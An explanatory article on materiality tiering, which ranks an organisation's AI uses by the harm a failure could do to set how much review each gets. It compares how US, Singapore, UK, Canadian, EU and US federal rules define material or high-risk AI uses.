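# Materiality tiering: ranking AI uses by consequence to decide how much oversight each one gets

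## What is materiality tiering, and why ration oversight at all?

Materiality tiering means sorting an organisation's uses of artificial intelligence (AI) into ranked groups, or tiers, by how much harm a failure could do, and setting the amount of review each tier gets. A use is one AI system applied to one purpose in one setting. A bank that runs the same language model to summarise internal meetings and to draft credit memos for small-business loans has two uses. It would normally put them in different tiers, because a bad summary wastes staff time, while a bad credit memo can lose the bank money or lead it to wrongly deny an applicant a loan.

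Banks tiered their statistical models this way well before chat assistants existed. The European Union's AI Act now puts a version of the idea into law, and financial regulators expect it of the firms they supervise. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions. MAS expects firms to apply them "in a risk-proportionate manner", according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The requirements start in October 2027, except those on the AI life cycle, which start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

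### The arithmetic of review

A hypothetical company has 400 AI uses and 6,000 staff hours a year to review them. A full review, with independent testing and a written report, takes 80 hours, while a light review, in which a reviewer reads a form and asks the owner a few questions, takes 4.

Fully reviewing every use would take 32,000 hours, more than five times what the company has. An equal split gives each use 15 hours, nearly four times what the meeting summariser needs and less than a fifth of what the credit memos need. If the company instead fully reviews the 50 uses that could do the most damage and lightly reviews the other 350, it spends 4,000 hours on the first group and 1,400 on the second. The total is 5,400 hours, which leaves 600 for changes during the year.

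The result depends heavily on how many uses go into the top tier, and this company has the resources for at most 57. Published figures for the top tier's share vary. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, by the consultancy BCG, reserves the deepest review for 5% to 15% of applications. Tech Monitor reports that in a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 16% of AI uses counted as high materiality, 22% as medium and 62% as low. *Model risk tiering*, a study of practice at financial firms by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian, suggests that a higher tier is too broad if it holds more than about 30% to 40% of a firm's models, and that any tier is too narrow if it holds fewer than about 10%. The following totals apply these shares to the invented company, with a light review for every use outside the top tier.

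| Uses in full review | Source of the share | Hours needed | Against 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (5%) | BCG, lower end | 3,120 | 2,880 under |
| 50 (12.5%) | The example above | 5,400 | 600 under |
| 60 (15%) | BCG, upper end | 6,160 | 160 over |
| 64 (16%) | UK survey, high materiality | 6,464 | 464 over |
| 120 (30%) | Kiritz and colleagues, start of "too broad" | 10,720 | 4,720 over |
| 400 (100%) | No tiering | 32,000 | 26,000 over |

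The value of an hour of review depends on the chance that the use has a serious fault, the chance that the hour will uncover it, and the harm the fault would otherwise do. If two uses are equally likely to be faulty and equally easy to check, but one could do a hundred times the harm, an hour on that one is worth a hundred times as much. The case for allocating hours by consequence is therefore stronger the more harm varies across the inventory. In a company whose 400 uses could all do about the same damage, it would gain nothing. Tiering by consequence also leaves out the likelihood of failure, which is why many of the firms that Kiritz and colleagues observed score that as well.

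The same paper describes a firm that did not ration oversight. Its large validation unit examined every model to a single high standard and fell so far behind that the delays held up the business. To shrink its workload, the unit then declared all non-statistical models out of scope, which got the firm into trouble with its supervisors over models for stress testing and for detecting money laundering. BCG similarly reports that many companies have gone from a handful of AI systems to hundreds, that low-risk requests take attention away from high-risk ones, and that some teams give up on approval and deploy without it. These are consultants' observations, without counts, so they show that uniform review can fail in this way but not how often it does.

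A sceptic could object that 6,000 hours is a choice, since the company could hire more reviewers or run fewer AI systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that take actions through software toward a goal), recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by tier and by period. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation has to slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. That seems right, because tiering only divides the hours available, and a company can follow its scheme exactly while the total remains far too small.

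### The steps of a scheme

A tiering scheme begins with an inventory, a list of the AI uses an organisation knows it has. An unlisted use gets no tier and no review. In *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a paper on practice at banks, MAS reports that banks mostly keep a formal inventory, and that entries generally cover a system's purpose, jurisdiction, owner, dependencies and materiality rating. The entry also sets the scope of the approval. MAS warns that approval in one country should not carry over automatically to another, because the data and assumptions may differ there and the system may not perform as expected.

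The organisation then needs criteria. MAS groups the ones it found under impact on the bank, its customers and others; complexity, including the novelty of the setting; and reliance on the AI. In *Materiality*, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has institutions consider the application's purpose and its role in decisions, how critical the activity is, and how likely and how damaging a disruption would be. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) adds whether errors can be reversed. A tax office can resend a letter that went to the wrong department, but a later correction can't undo the hardship of a family that has gone three months without its benefits.

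Practitioners use the criteria to assign each model to a tier. According to Kiritz and colleagues, few rank their models one by one. Most use three or perhaps four tiers, since a finer ranking would change few decisions about what to review and would give a false impression of precision.

Each tier carries its own package of review, and review can mean quite different kinds of work:

- testing, in which staff run the system on cases where they know the right answer;
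- independent validation, in which people who did not build the system re-examine its data, design and test results;
- sign-off, in which a named manager or committee accepts the risk before launch;
- human approval of outputs, in which a person checks individual results before anyone acts on them;
- monitoring, in which staff watch the running system for falling accuracy, complaints or changes in use.

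The banks that MAS describes apply baseline requirements to all AI. Systems of higher materiality must also pass an independent validation or review before launch, while at most of the banks a peer review is enough for the rest. An organisation validates a system roughly once per version, but approving its outputs takes attention every day, in proportion to their volume. More human approval is not always safer, either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of human approval for AI agents, found that safety peaked below the maximum rate of referral to a person, because routine requests use up attention that the person needs for dangerous ones.

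The last step is re-tiering, which means assigning the tier again after the use, the model, its permissions or its scale has changed. Most banks in the MAS paper have a process for checking that old ratings still fit. Kiritz and colleagues note that a move up creates extra work for owners and reviewers, that a move down can make earlier work look wasted, and that frequent moves in either direction undermine acceptance of the scheme. Re-tiering also requires spare review hours. The invented company's 600 spare hours would cover seven more full reviews, so an eighth move up in the same year would have to wait or displace other work. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* suggests deciding some of these changes in advance with "if-then" triggers, so that a given capability, pattern of incidents or sign of misuse automatically brings in stricter controls.

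### Materiality and related terms

The materiality of an AI use is how much its failure or misuse would matter to the organisation or to the people affected. The word comes from accounting and securities law, where an error or omission is material if it could change the judgement of a reasonable investor. An auditor can leave a two-hundred-dollar misclassification in a multinational's accounts uncorrected, for example. Bank supervisors later applied the word to models. The consultancy Management Solutions points out that US guidance of 2011 used it only in general terms. The 2026 revision, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines it by a model's exposure and purpose.

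How material a use is depends on whose losses count. The US guidance concerns adverse financial consequences, while the MAS paper lists customers and other stakeholders alongside the bank. A system that wrongly rejects a few hundred loan applicants might barely affect a large bank's results but matter a great deal to the applicants.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much money, how many decisions or how many people depend on the output | A pricing model covers $2 billion of mortgages |
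| Reliance | How far the organisation acts on the output without independent human judgement | A filter rejects job applications that no recruiter ever reads |
| Inherent materiality | Materiality before taking safeguards into account | A chatbot could misinform any of 50,000 customers about refunds |
| Residual materiality | Materiality after taking safeguards into account | The same chatbot can only quote approved text, so few customers get a wrong answer |
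| Under-tiering | Placing a use in a lower tier than the scheme's own criteria call for | The job filter gets a light review because its owner called it a sorting tool |
| Over-tiering | Placing a use in a higher tier than the criteria call for | The meeting summariser gets an 80-hour review |

AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* warns organisations against both over-tiering and under-tiering. In the invented company, over-tiering one use wastes 76 hours, enough time for nineteen light reviews, and the use's owner will probably complain about the delay. Under-tiering saves 76 hours and pleases the owner, so it is likely to go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

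Most of the schemes that Kiritz and colleagues studied tier on inherent rather than residual risk, which they justify by arguing that residual tiering is circular. A poorly controlled model would go into the high tier because its controls are poor. The added oversight would improve the controls, and at the next assessment the model would drop to a lower tier and lose the oversight that made it safe. Residual ratings also make it almost impossible to compare a model that has been examined with one whose faults are not yet known. MAS nevertheless proposed in its 2025 draft that firms assess both inherent and residual materiality, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary. The two are hard to separate in practice. The 2024 MAS paper counts human involvement as a mitigant within reliance, so a bank that scores reliance includes one safeguard in a rating that may otherwise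 exclude safeguards.

### The tier of a use and the tier of a model

AI laboratories also rank by danger, but they rank models rather than uses. Their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling severe risks, typically contain capability thresholds. The lab commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *Calibrate accountability inputs to risk levels*, calls tiering by capability "another kind of tiering" and reports suggestions that highly capable models might need certification before release.

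Materiality tiering ranks a model by what depends on it at a particular company, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model could do anywhere, in anybody's hands. The two often give different answers. A company may use one of the world's most capable models only to tidy up meeting notes, which is a low-tier use, while a six-variable formula far below any lab's threshold may decide who gets a mortgage. Kiritz and colleagues mention firms that suffered severe regulatory and reputational trouble because they failed to validate "simple but highly risky models" rigorously. They insist that a tier describes a model together with its uses.

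### What the argument for tiering assumes

Rationing oversight by tier works only if the company can judge the consequences of each use in advance, the use doesn't change after the company assigns it a tier, and failures in the low tier stay small.

Even banks with decades of data find it hard to judge consequence in advance. The firms in Kiritz and colleagues' study found it surprisingly difficult to estimate how much an error in a model would change the result. Many measure something easier, such as the value of the portfolio the model covers or the number of customers involved. These proxies are reasonable, but they only measure the scale of the model's use, and a small error in a large portfolio may do less damage than a large error in a small one.

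Uses also change over time. Staff may use a tool far more than anyone predicted, business volume can jump, and new uses can appear that weren't on the original form. An assistant that a team adopted to draft replies to customers may be settling their complaints a year later. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and monitor its performance, but it should also watch for conditions under which the model could become material.

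The belief that low-tier failures stay small is the easiest to overlook, because it is true of almost every low-tier use on its own. It can fail when uses have something in common. Under the US guidance, banks should assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, since shared data, assumptions or methods can make several models go wrong at once. AI products bought from the same supplier raise this problem directly. In the UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) already made up 17% of AI uses. Results from the 2026 edition are due at the end of this year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. If 200 of the invented company's 350 lightly reviewed uses run on one vendor's model, a bad update reaches all 200 at once, and no reviewer has spent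 more than four hours on any of them.

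## How do banks and their supervisors decide which AI uses are material?

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Exposure and purpose in the US guidance

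On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on both its exposure and its purpose. A bank can measure exposure, for instance by the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a judgement about what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A bank might have one model that forecasts losses on a $300 million loan book and another that predicts which of the same borrowers will open a marketing email. Both models cover the same portfolio, but the loss model has the more important purpose.

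Either factor alone can warrant closer oversight. The agencies give no dollar thresholds, number of tiers or formula for combining the two, so each bank has to set its own. They also note that similar models can present different risks at different banks. A $200 million portfolio is 0.5% of the assets of a $40 billion bank but only 0.01% of the assets of a $2 trillion one.

Banks judge a model's inherent risk separately from its inherent materiality, which concerns consequences. In SR 26-2, inherent risk means the features that make a model more likely to be wrong, such as its complexity, its assumptions and the limits of its data. A simple, well-tested formula has low inherent risk, but it is highly material if it prices every mortgage at a bank. A complex neural network that forecasts demand in the staff canteen has almost no materiality, despite its high inherent risk. A model's overall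 risk reflects both, and assessing each one separately lets a bank see whether the model needs attention because it is likely to be wrong or because so much depends on it.

The rating affects how much testing, validation and monitoring a model gets. A bank may only need to identify and monitor an immaterial model. For a highly material one, validators would examine the design and assumptions in depth and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Validation generally comes before first use. If the business urgently needs the model sooner, the agencies suggest restricting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. They also warn that misuse can make a sound model high-risk. A bank that applies a model built on salaried customers to the self-employed should at least consider a fresh analysis.

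Rating models one at a time can miss dependencies between them. Suppose a bank estimates customers' incomes with a small model, and its credit-limit, mortgage and debt-collection models all use that estimate as an input. The bank doesn't lend on the estimate alone, so the income model's own exposure may look low, but an error in it would affect three large portfolios. The aggregate assessment that the agencies ask for should include such dependencies, and the inventory has to be detailed enough to show them.

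The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. They can't enforce it, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

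Generative and agentic AI are out of scope because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing, so banks have to choose controls for them under their general risk management. The definition of a model also excludes some simpler tools, including rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A rule of thumb that caps every customer's credit at twice their monthly income may therefore not count as a model to be rated, even if it affects more people than any of the bank's models.

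Some of these gaps may close. The OCC reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. A separate 2026 OCC framework deals with AI agents. State examiners, who supervise many of the banks below the $30 billion line, have had their own AI playbook since September 2026.

### Impact, complexity and reliance in Singapore

MAS took the opposite approach to scope. Its guidelines cover all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. MAS opened a consultation on them on 13 November 2025 and issued them on 7 October 2026. Small firms are not exempt. Each firm works out how to meet the expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

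The consultation draft based materiality on impact, complexity and reliance, according to Baker McKenzie, the same criteria that MAS had found at banks in 2024. A fraud filter that blocks card payments by itself would score higher on reliance than one that sends suspicious payments to an analyst, even if both run the same software.

Singapore counts complexity towards materiality, whereas the United States counts it towards inherent risk. The difference matters most for simple systems with large consequences. A bank that averages its scores for the three Singapore criteria could rate a plain lending formula as only moderately material because the formula is easy to understand. Under SR 26-2, the formula's simplicity does not affect its materiality.

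MAS proposed rating each use both before and after safeguards. A firm that does this can avoid the circularity of residual tiering by using the inherent rating to set how much review a use gets and the residual rating to decide whether it is safe enough to launch. If a chatbot has high inherent materiality but safeguards bring its residual rating down to low, the firm can launch it but should keep testing the safeguards as often as it would for a high-tier use.

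Firms also need someone to settle disputes over ratings, because an owner who wants to launch quickly has a reason to argue for a low rating, while a reviewer who would be blamed for a failure has a reason to argue for a high one. MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risk with clear accountabilities and to set the firm's risk appetite, framework and policies. Presumably, each firm should name the person or committee that makes the final decision, and disputes that can't be settled at a lower level would go to senior management. The US agencies address the same problem through "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. A junior validator who can object to a rating but can't stop a launch would not meet that description.

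The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). In the final version, the 12 months apply only to oversight and risk management systems (Sections 3 and 4). Firms have until 7 October 2028 for life-cycle controls and for the skills and capacity to use AI (Sections 5 and 6). This order makes sense, since a firm has to know which uses are material before it can match controls to them. It also means a firm could have a list of its most consequential uses for up to a year before MAS expects full controls on them.

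MAS kept the broad scope despite objections from the industry. In January, ASIFMA (2026), the regional association for securities firms, called the draft's definition of AI "overly broad" and argued that full governance of low-impact internal tools would be disproportionate, according to Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says*. It also asked MAS to stop using "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. The choice of word can change the tier, since one model can have uses in several tiers. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, called the draft "detailed and relatively prescriptive". MAS said that respondents had expressed "strong support" for a risk-proportionate approach, which is compatible with these objections because a firm can support proportionality and still doubt that the rules will be proportionate in practice.

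The burden of overseeing low-tier tools depends on how firms handle them. MAS's announcement of the draft, reposted by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), tied controls to assessed materiality, so a low rating should bring light controls. But the firm still has to find, list and rate each tool. At a large bank with hundreds of small tools, even half an hour each adds up to weeks of work.

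In March 2026, MAS published a toolkit to give firms practical help. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners developed it under Project MindForge, an industry project on AI risk. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes the main part as a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, covering traditional, generative and agentic AI. The participating firms supplied the accompanying case studies, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. A shorter handbook for executives is meant to support firms with different levels of AI experience, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. The consortium wrote the toolkit while the guidelines were still a draft, so a firm that copies a rating method from it should check the method against the October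 text.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in a 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect in May 2027.

| Regime | Criteria | Scope | Who rates | What a high rating triggers |
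|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Exposure and purpose, with inherent risk judged separately | Mainly banks above $30 billion; excludes generative and agentic AI | The bank, subject to effective challenge | More rigorous testing, validation and monitoring |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | Impact, complexity and reliance (2025 draft) | All financial institutions and all AI | The firm, overseen by its board and senior management | Controls in proportion to materiality |
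| UK, SS1/23 | Materiality (size and purpose), plus complexity | Banks, building societies and designated investment firms that may use their own models to calculate capital | The firm, with periodic independent reassessment | Priority in validation and stronger controls |
| Canada, E-23 | Portfolio size, purpose, complexity, autonomy, data quality and customer impact, among others | Federally regulated financial institutions; includes AI models | The institution, by its own rating method | More intensive review and monitoring |

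All four leave the rating to the firm, which knows its own business best but also has to pay for the review. The PRA does the most to check that rating, because it expects an informed, objective person to reassess each model's tier periodically.

Under SR 26-2 a model produces "quantitative estimates", but the PRA's definition also covers qualitative outputs, so a system that writes text can count as a model in the UK. The PRA also wants firms to consider applying model controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. A British bank would therefore have more reason than an American one to examine a complicated set of lending rules, even if they have no basis in statistical theory.

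### Two uses under two regimes

A hypothetical bank with $60 billion in assets operates in the United States and Singapore. A statistical model automatically sets and changes the credit limits of its 900,000 card customers, who owe $4 billion in total. Staff look at a case only if a customer complains. The bank's office staff also use a language model to summarise internal meetings.

The credit-limit model is plainly material under SR 26-2. It affects balances worth almost 7% of the bank's assets, and its purpose is to manage credit risk. It would also rate highly in Singapore, because a fault could hurt both the bank and its customers, and because the bank acts on the output without human judgement. Its complexity might be only moderate if the bank has used similar models for years.

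The regimes start to differ when the bank adds a safeguard, such as requiring staff to approve any cut of more than 30% to a customer's limit. That reduces reliance on the model, so its residual rating in Singapore could fall. Its materiality under SR 26-2 would probably stay the same, because the model still covers the same portfolio for the same purpose.

They may also disagree about a small trial. If the bank tests the model on 4,000 customers who together owe $6 million, the exposure is 0.01% of its assets. A US reviewer could argue that the trial is immaterial, and a colleague could reply that managing credit risk is an important purpose at any scale. SR 26-2 is compatible with either view. In Singapore, the 4,000 customers count under impact and the automatic decisions count under reliance, so the lowest tier would be harder to justify.

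The meeting summariser is outside SR 26-2 because it is generative AI. In Singapore it is in scope and needs a rating, normally a low one, because the people who attended the meeting can correct a bad summary. But a language model might score high on complexity, and a crude scoring method could lift the summariser above the lowest tier for that reason alone. The bank could prevent this kind of over-tiering, which ASIFMA fears, by deciding that complexity never raises a tier when impact is minimal.

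Now suppose the credit committee starts using the summariser for its minutes, and these become the official record of why the bank approved or refused a loan. If the summariser leaves out a condition on a $20 million loan, staff may pay out the money without it. In Singapore, the bank should rate the use again because both impact and reliance have risen. In the United States, the summariser is still outside SR 26-2. A careful bank would add controls under its general risk management, but SR 26-2 gives it no materiality test for this use. The regimes therefore differ most over generative AI used for consequential work, which is likely to become more common at banks.

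### Whose harm counts?

Critics can object that a bank's materiality rating measures harm to the bank rather than to its customers. This objection is strongest against the US guidance, in which the agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and tie exposure to the bank's business decisions.

Suppose a fault in the credit-limit model wrongly cuts the limits of 3,000 customers, and each borrows $2,000 less for three months. At 20% annual interest, the bank loses about $300,000 in income, or 0.0005% of its assets. A customer who was counting on the money to repair a car may be unable to get to work. At a larger bank, the same fault would harm each customer just as much, but the bank's loss would be a smaller share of its assets. A rating that compares harm with the size of the balance sheet will therefore tend to give customers less weight at bigger banks.

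The US regime relies on other laws to protect customers. Federal law forbids discrimination in lending whatever tier the bank has chosen, and the agencies say that they may still act on violations of law that stem from poorly managed model risk. A bank should also give more weight to a model that helps it meet regulatory requirements. This division is reasonable for agencies whose model guidance is about the soundness of banks. But legal penalties come after the damage, and the tier determines how closely anyone checks the model for faults beforehand. A wrongful cut may also be legal if the model is inaccurate but affects customers of every group alike. In the same April bulletin, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues. This changed no consumer law, but it removed a document that had covered credit models and compliance together.

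The PRA is closer to the US agencies than to MAS here. Under SS1/23, a firm may count the customers a model applies to as a measure of the model's size, but the consequences it weighs are those for its own solvency and financial performance. A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, oversees how firms treat customers. OSFI lists customer impact among the factors an institution can use in its ratings.

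MAS answers the objection most directly, by counting harm to customers as part of impact. Baker McKenzie notes that MAS also intends the guidelines to complement its 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which Linklaters dates to 2018. But including customer harm doesn't determine how much weight it gets. If a firm set the top of its impact scale at a $50 million loss to itself or serious harm to 100,000 customers, the harm to the 3,000 people whose limits were wrongly cut would score very low.

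A high tier also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will look for harm to customers. The credit-limit model would get a full validation under either regime, but validators who judge it by credit losses could easily miss the wrongful cuts. A reliable customer whose limit is cut by mistake doesn't default, so the mistake never shows up as a loss. To find it, the validators would have to check how many customers paid on time after the model cut their limits, and compare them with similar customers whose limits it left unchanged.

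## Where do governments draw the line for high-risk uses?

Banks mostly decide for themselves which uses are material, but some governments now make part of that decision by law. They define a class of uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, and set the same duties for every use in it. The European Union does this in the AI Act, which covers companies and public bodies. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the management of federal agencies, has done it for the agencies' own AI.

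The size of an organisation's exposure matters little in either scheme. If the hypothetical bank tested its credit-limit model on 4,000 people in Europe, the trial would probably fall into the same class as the full version with 900,000 customers. Both evaluate people's creditworthiness, a use on the EU's list.

### From prohibited to high-risk in the EU

A company first has to check its system against Article 5 of the Act, which bans some practices outright. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A banned system that is also on the high-risk list stays banned whatever safeguards the company adds, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus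 on artificial intelligence*. In light of these two bans, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises companies to review tools that can generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio.

If Article 5 does not apply, the company turns to Article 6, which sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first depends on product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Software that steers a surgical robot would normally qualify, but software that suggests recipes on a fridge door would not.

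The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, so a system in one of these areas qualifies by this route only if its specific use is listed. For example, a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording relates to employment, but the Commission does not class it as high-risk because it is not used to recruit or select people.

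The list can also leave out uses that a bank would rate as material. It covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of people, but not of companies. The Commission interprets this exclusion as applying even when the assessment extends to an owner who personally backs the company's loan. A language model that drafts credit memos for small-business loans could therefore fall outside the EU's high-risk class if the borrowers are companies.

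Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market. The Commission points out that a customer who later changes the purpose can take on the provider's duties. For example, an employer could take them on by converting an interview scheduler it bought into a tool that ranks candidates. General-purpose systems such as chat assistants are harder to classify this way because their users choose the purpose.

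### The exemption for minor roles

Some systems on the Annex III list hardly affect anyone's outcome. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt such a system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Would not be exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
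| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefit | Recommending an outcome for a particular claimant |

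All four conditions are based on the idea that an exempt system does not materially influence the decision, meaning that it has no effect on the decision's substance and therefore none on its outcome. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. A system that meets none of them stays in the high-risk class even if the provider can show that harm is unlikely.

Splitting a system into parts does not exempt it from high-risk classification. Suppose one module extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job requirements, and a third sorts the results. Under the draft, the three count as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision. The Commission applies the same principle to linked AI agents.

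A small change in function can make a system high-risk. The Commission would exempt software that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description. If the software works out the qualifications itself, it would be high-risk, presumably because those choices affect who has a chance of getting the job.

An AI system always loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their work performance, finances, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any judgement about them. The exemption is lost even if the people profiled aren't the ones the decision is about. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal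 characteristics.

This rule allows few exemptions in hiring, consumer credit or benefits, because most consequential AI in those areas uses personal data to score people. The hiring tools that the Commission would exempt are mostly clerical, such as software that confirms a lawyer's bar membership, schedules interviews or acknowledges applications by email.

The provider makes the assessment itself, without prior approval from any authority. The provider must record why the system is on the list, which condition applies, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database, where a customer can check the claim. National market surveillance authorities can demand the record at any time and evaluate the classification. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties.

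### What is in force in Europe

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that negotiators agreed in May. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on 29 June. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the law firm Garrigues, reports that the amendments were published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

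The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and AKOS. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are ready before the duties begin. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, so fewer functions in regulated products should count as high-risk.

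The Omnibus also changed registration. The Commission had proposed to abolish it for exempted systems, which would have made it much harder for outsiders to learn that a provider had exempted itself, but the duty appears to have survived in altered form. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists changes to the registration requirement rather than its removal, and Lewis Silkin still includes registration in its advice to companies.

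The Commission's reading of Article 6(3) could also change. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities are likely to follow it, so a provider that departs from it should have a good argument ready.

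### The US test: a principal basis for a decision

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 merged two earlier categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one called "high-impact" (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*). A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety (Executive Office of the President, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). The full definition covers effects on civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, and access to critical government services and things like housing, credit and jobs.

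The output only has to be *a* principal basis, so an AI score could count even if an official weighs it alongside an interview. The memo gives no measure of how much weight is enough.

To make the test easier to apply, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, detecting fraud in government services, deciding on benefits, and screening or hiring federal employees. The list also includes translation when the translated response is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision. The list is not exhaustive, so agencies should also apply the definition to unlisted uses.

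Officials can rebut this presumption. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The agency must publish a summary of the determination and its justification, and OMB can ask to see the original. The Chief AI Officer may overturn the determination at any time, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it.

Another weakness in the wording is that OMB presumes a listed use to be high-impact when the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the main point an agency would want to contest. An agency could argue that its tool only supports a decision, so the presumption never applied and there is nothing to rebut in writing. The better reading is that any use in a listed category needs a written determination, because otherwise the easiest cases to dispute would leave no record.

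If a use is high-impact, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone who did not develop the system reviews and a named official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
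- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to document these practices. They must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply, with two exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The Chief AI Officer can also waive individual practices, after a written risk assessment, if following them would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Unlike a successful rebuttal, which removes all the practices, a waiver leaves the use classed as high-impact and subject to all the other practices.

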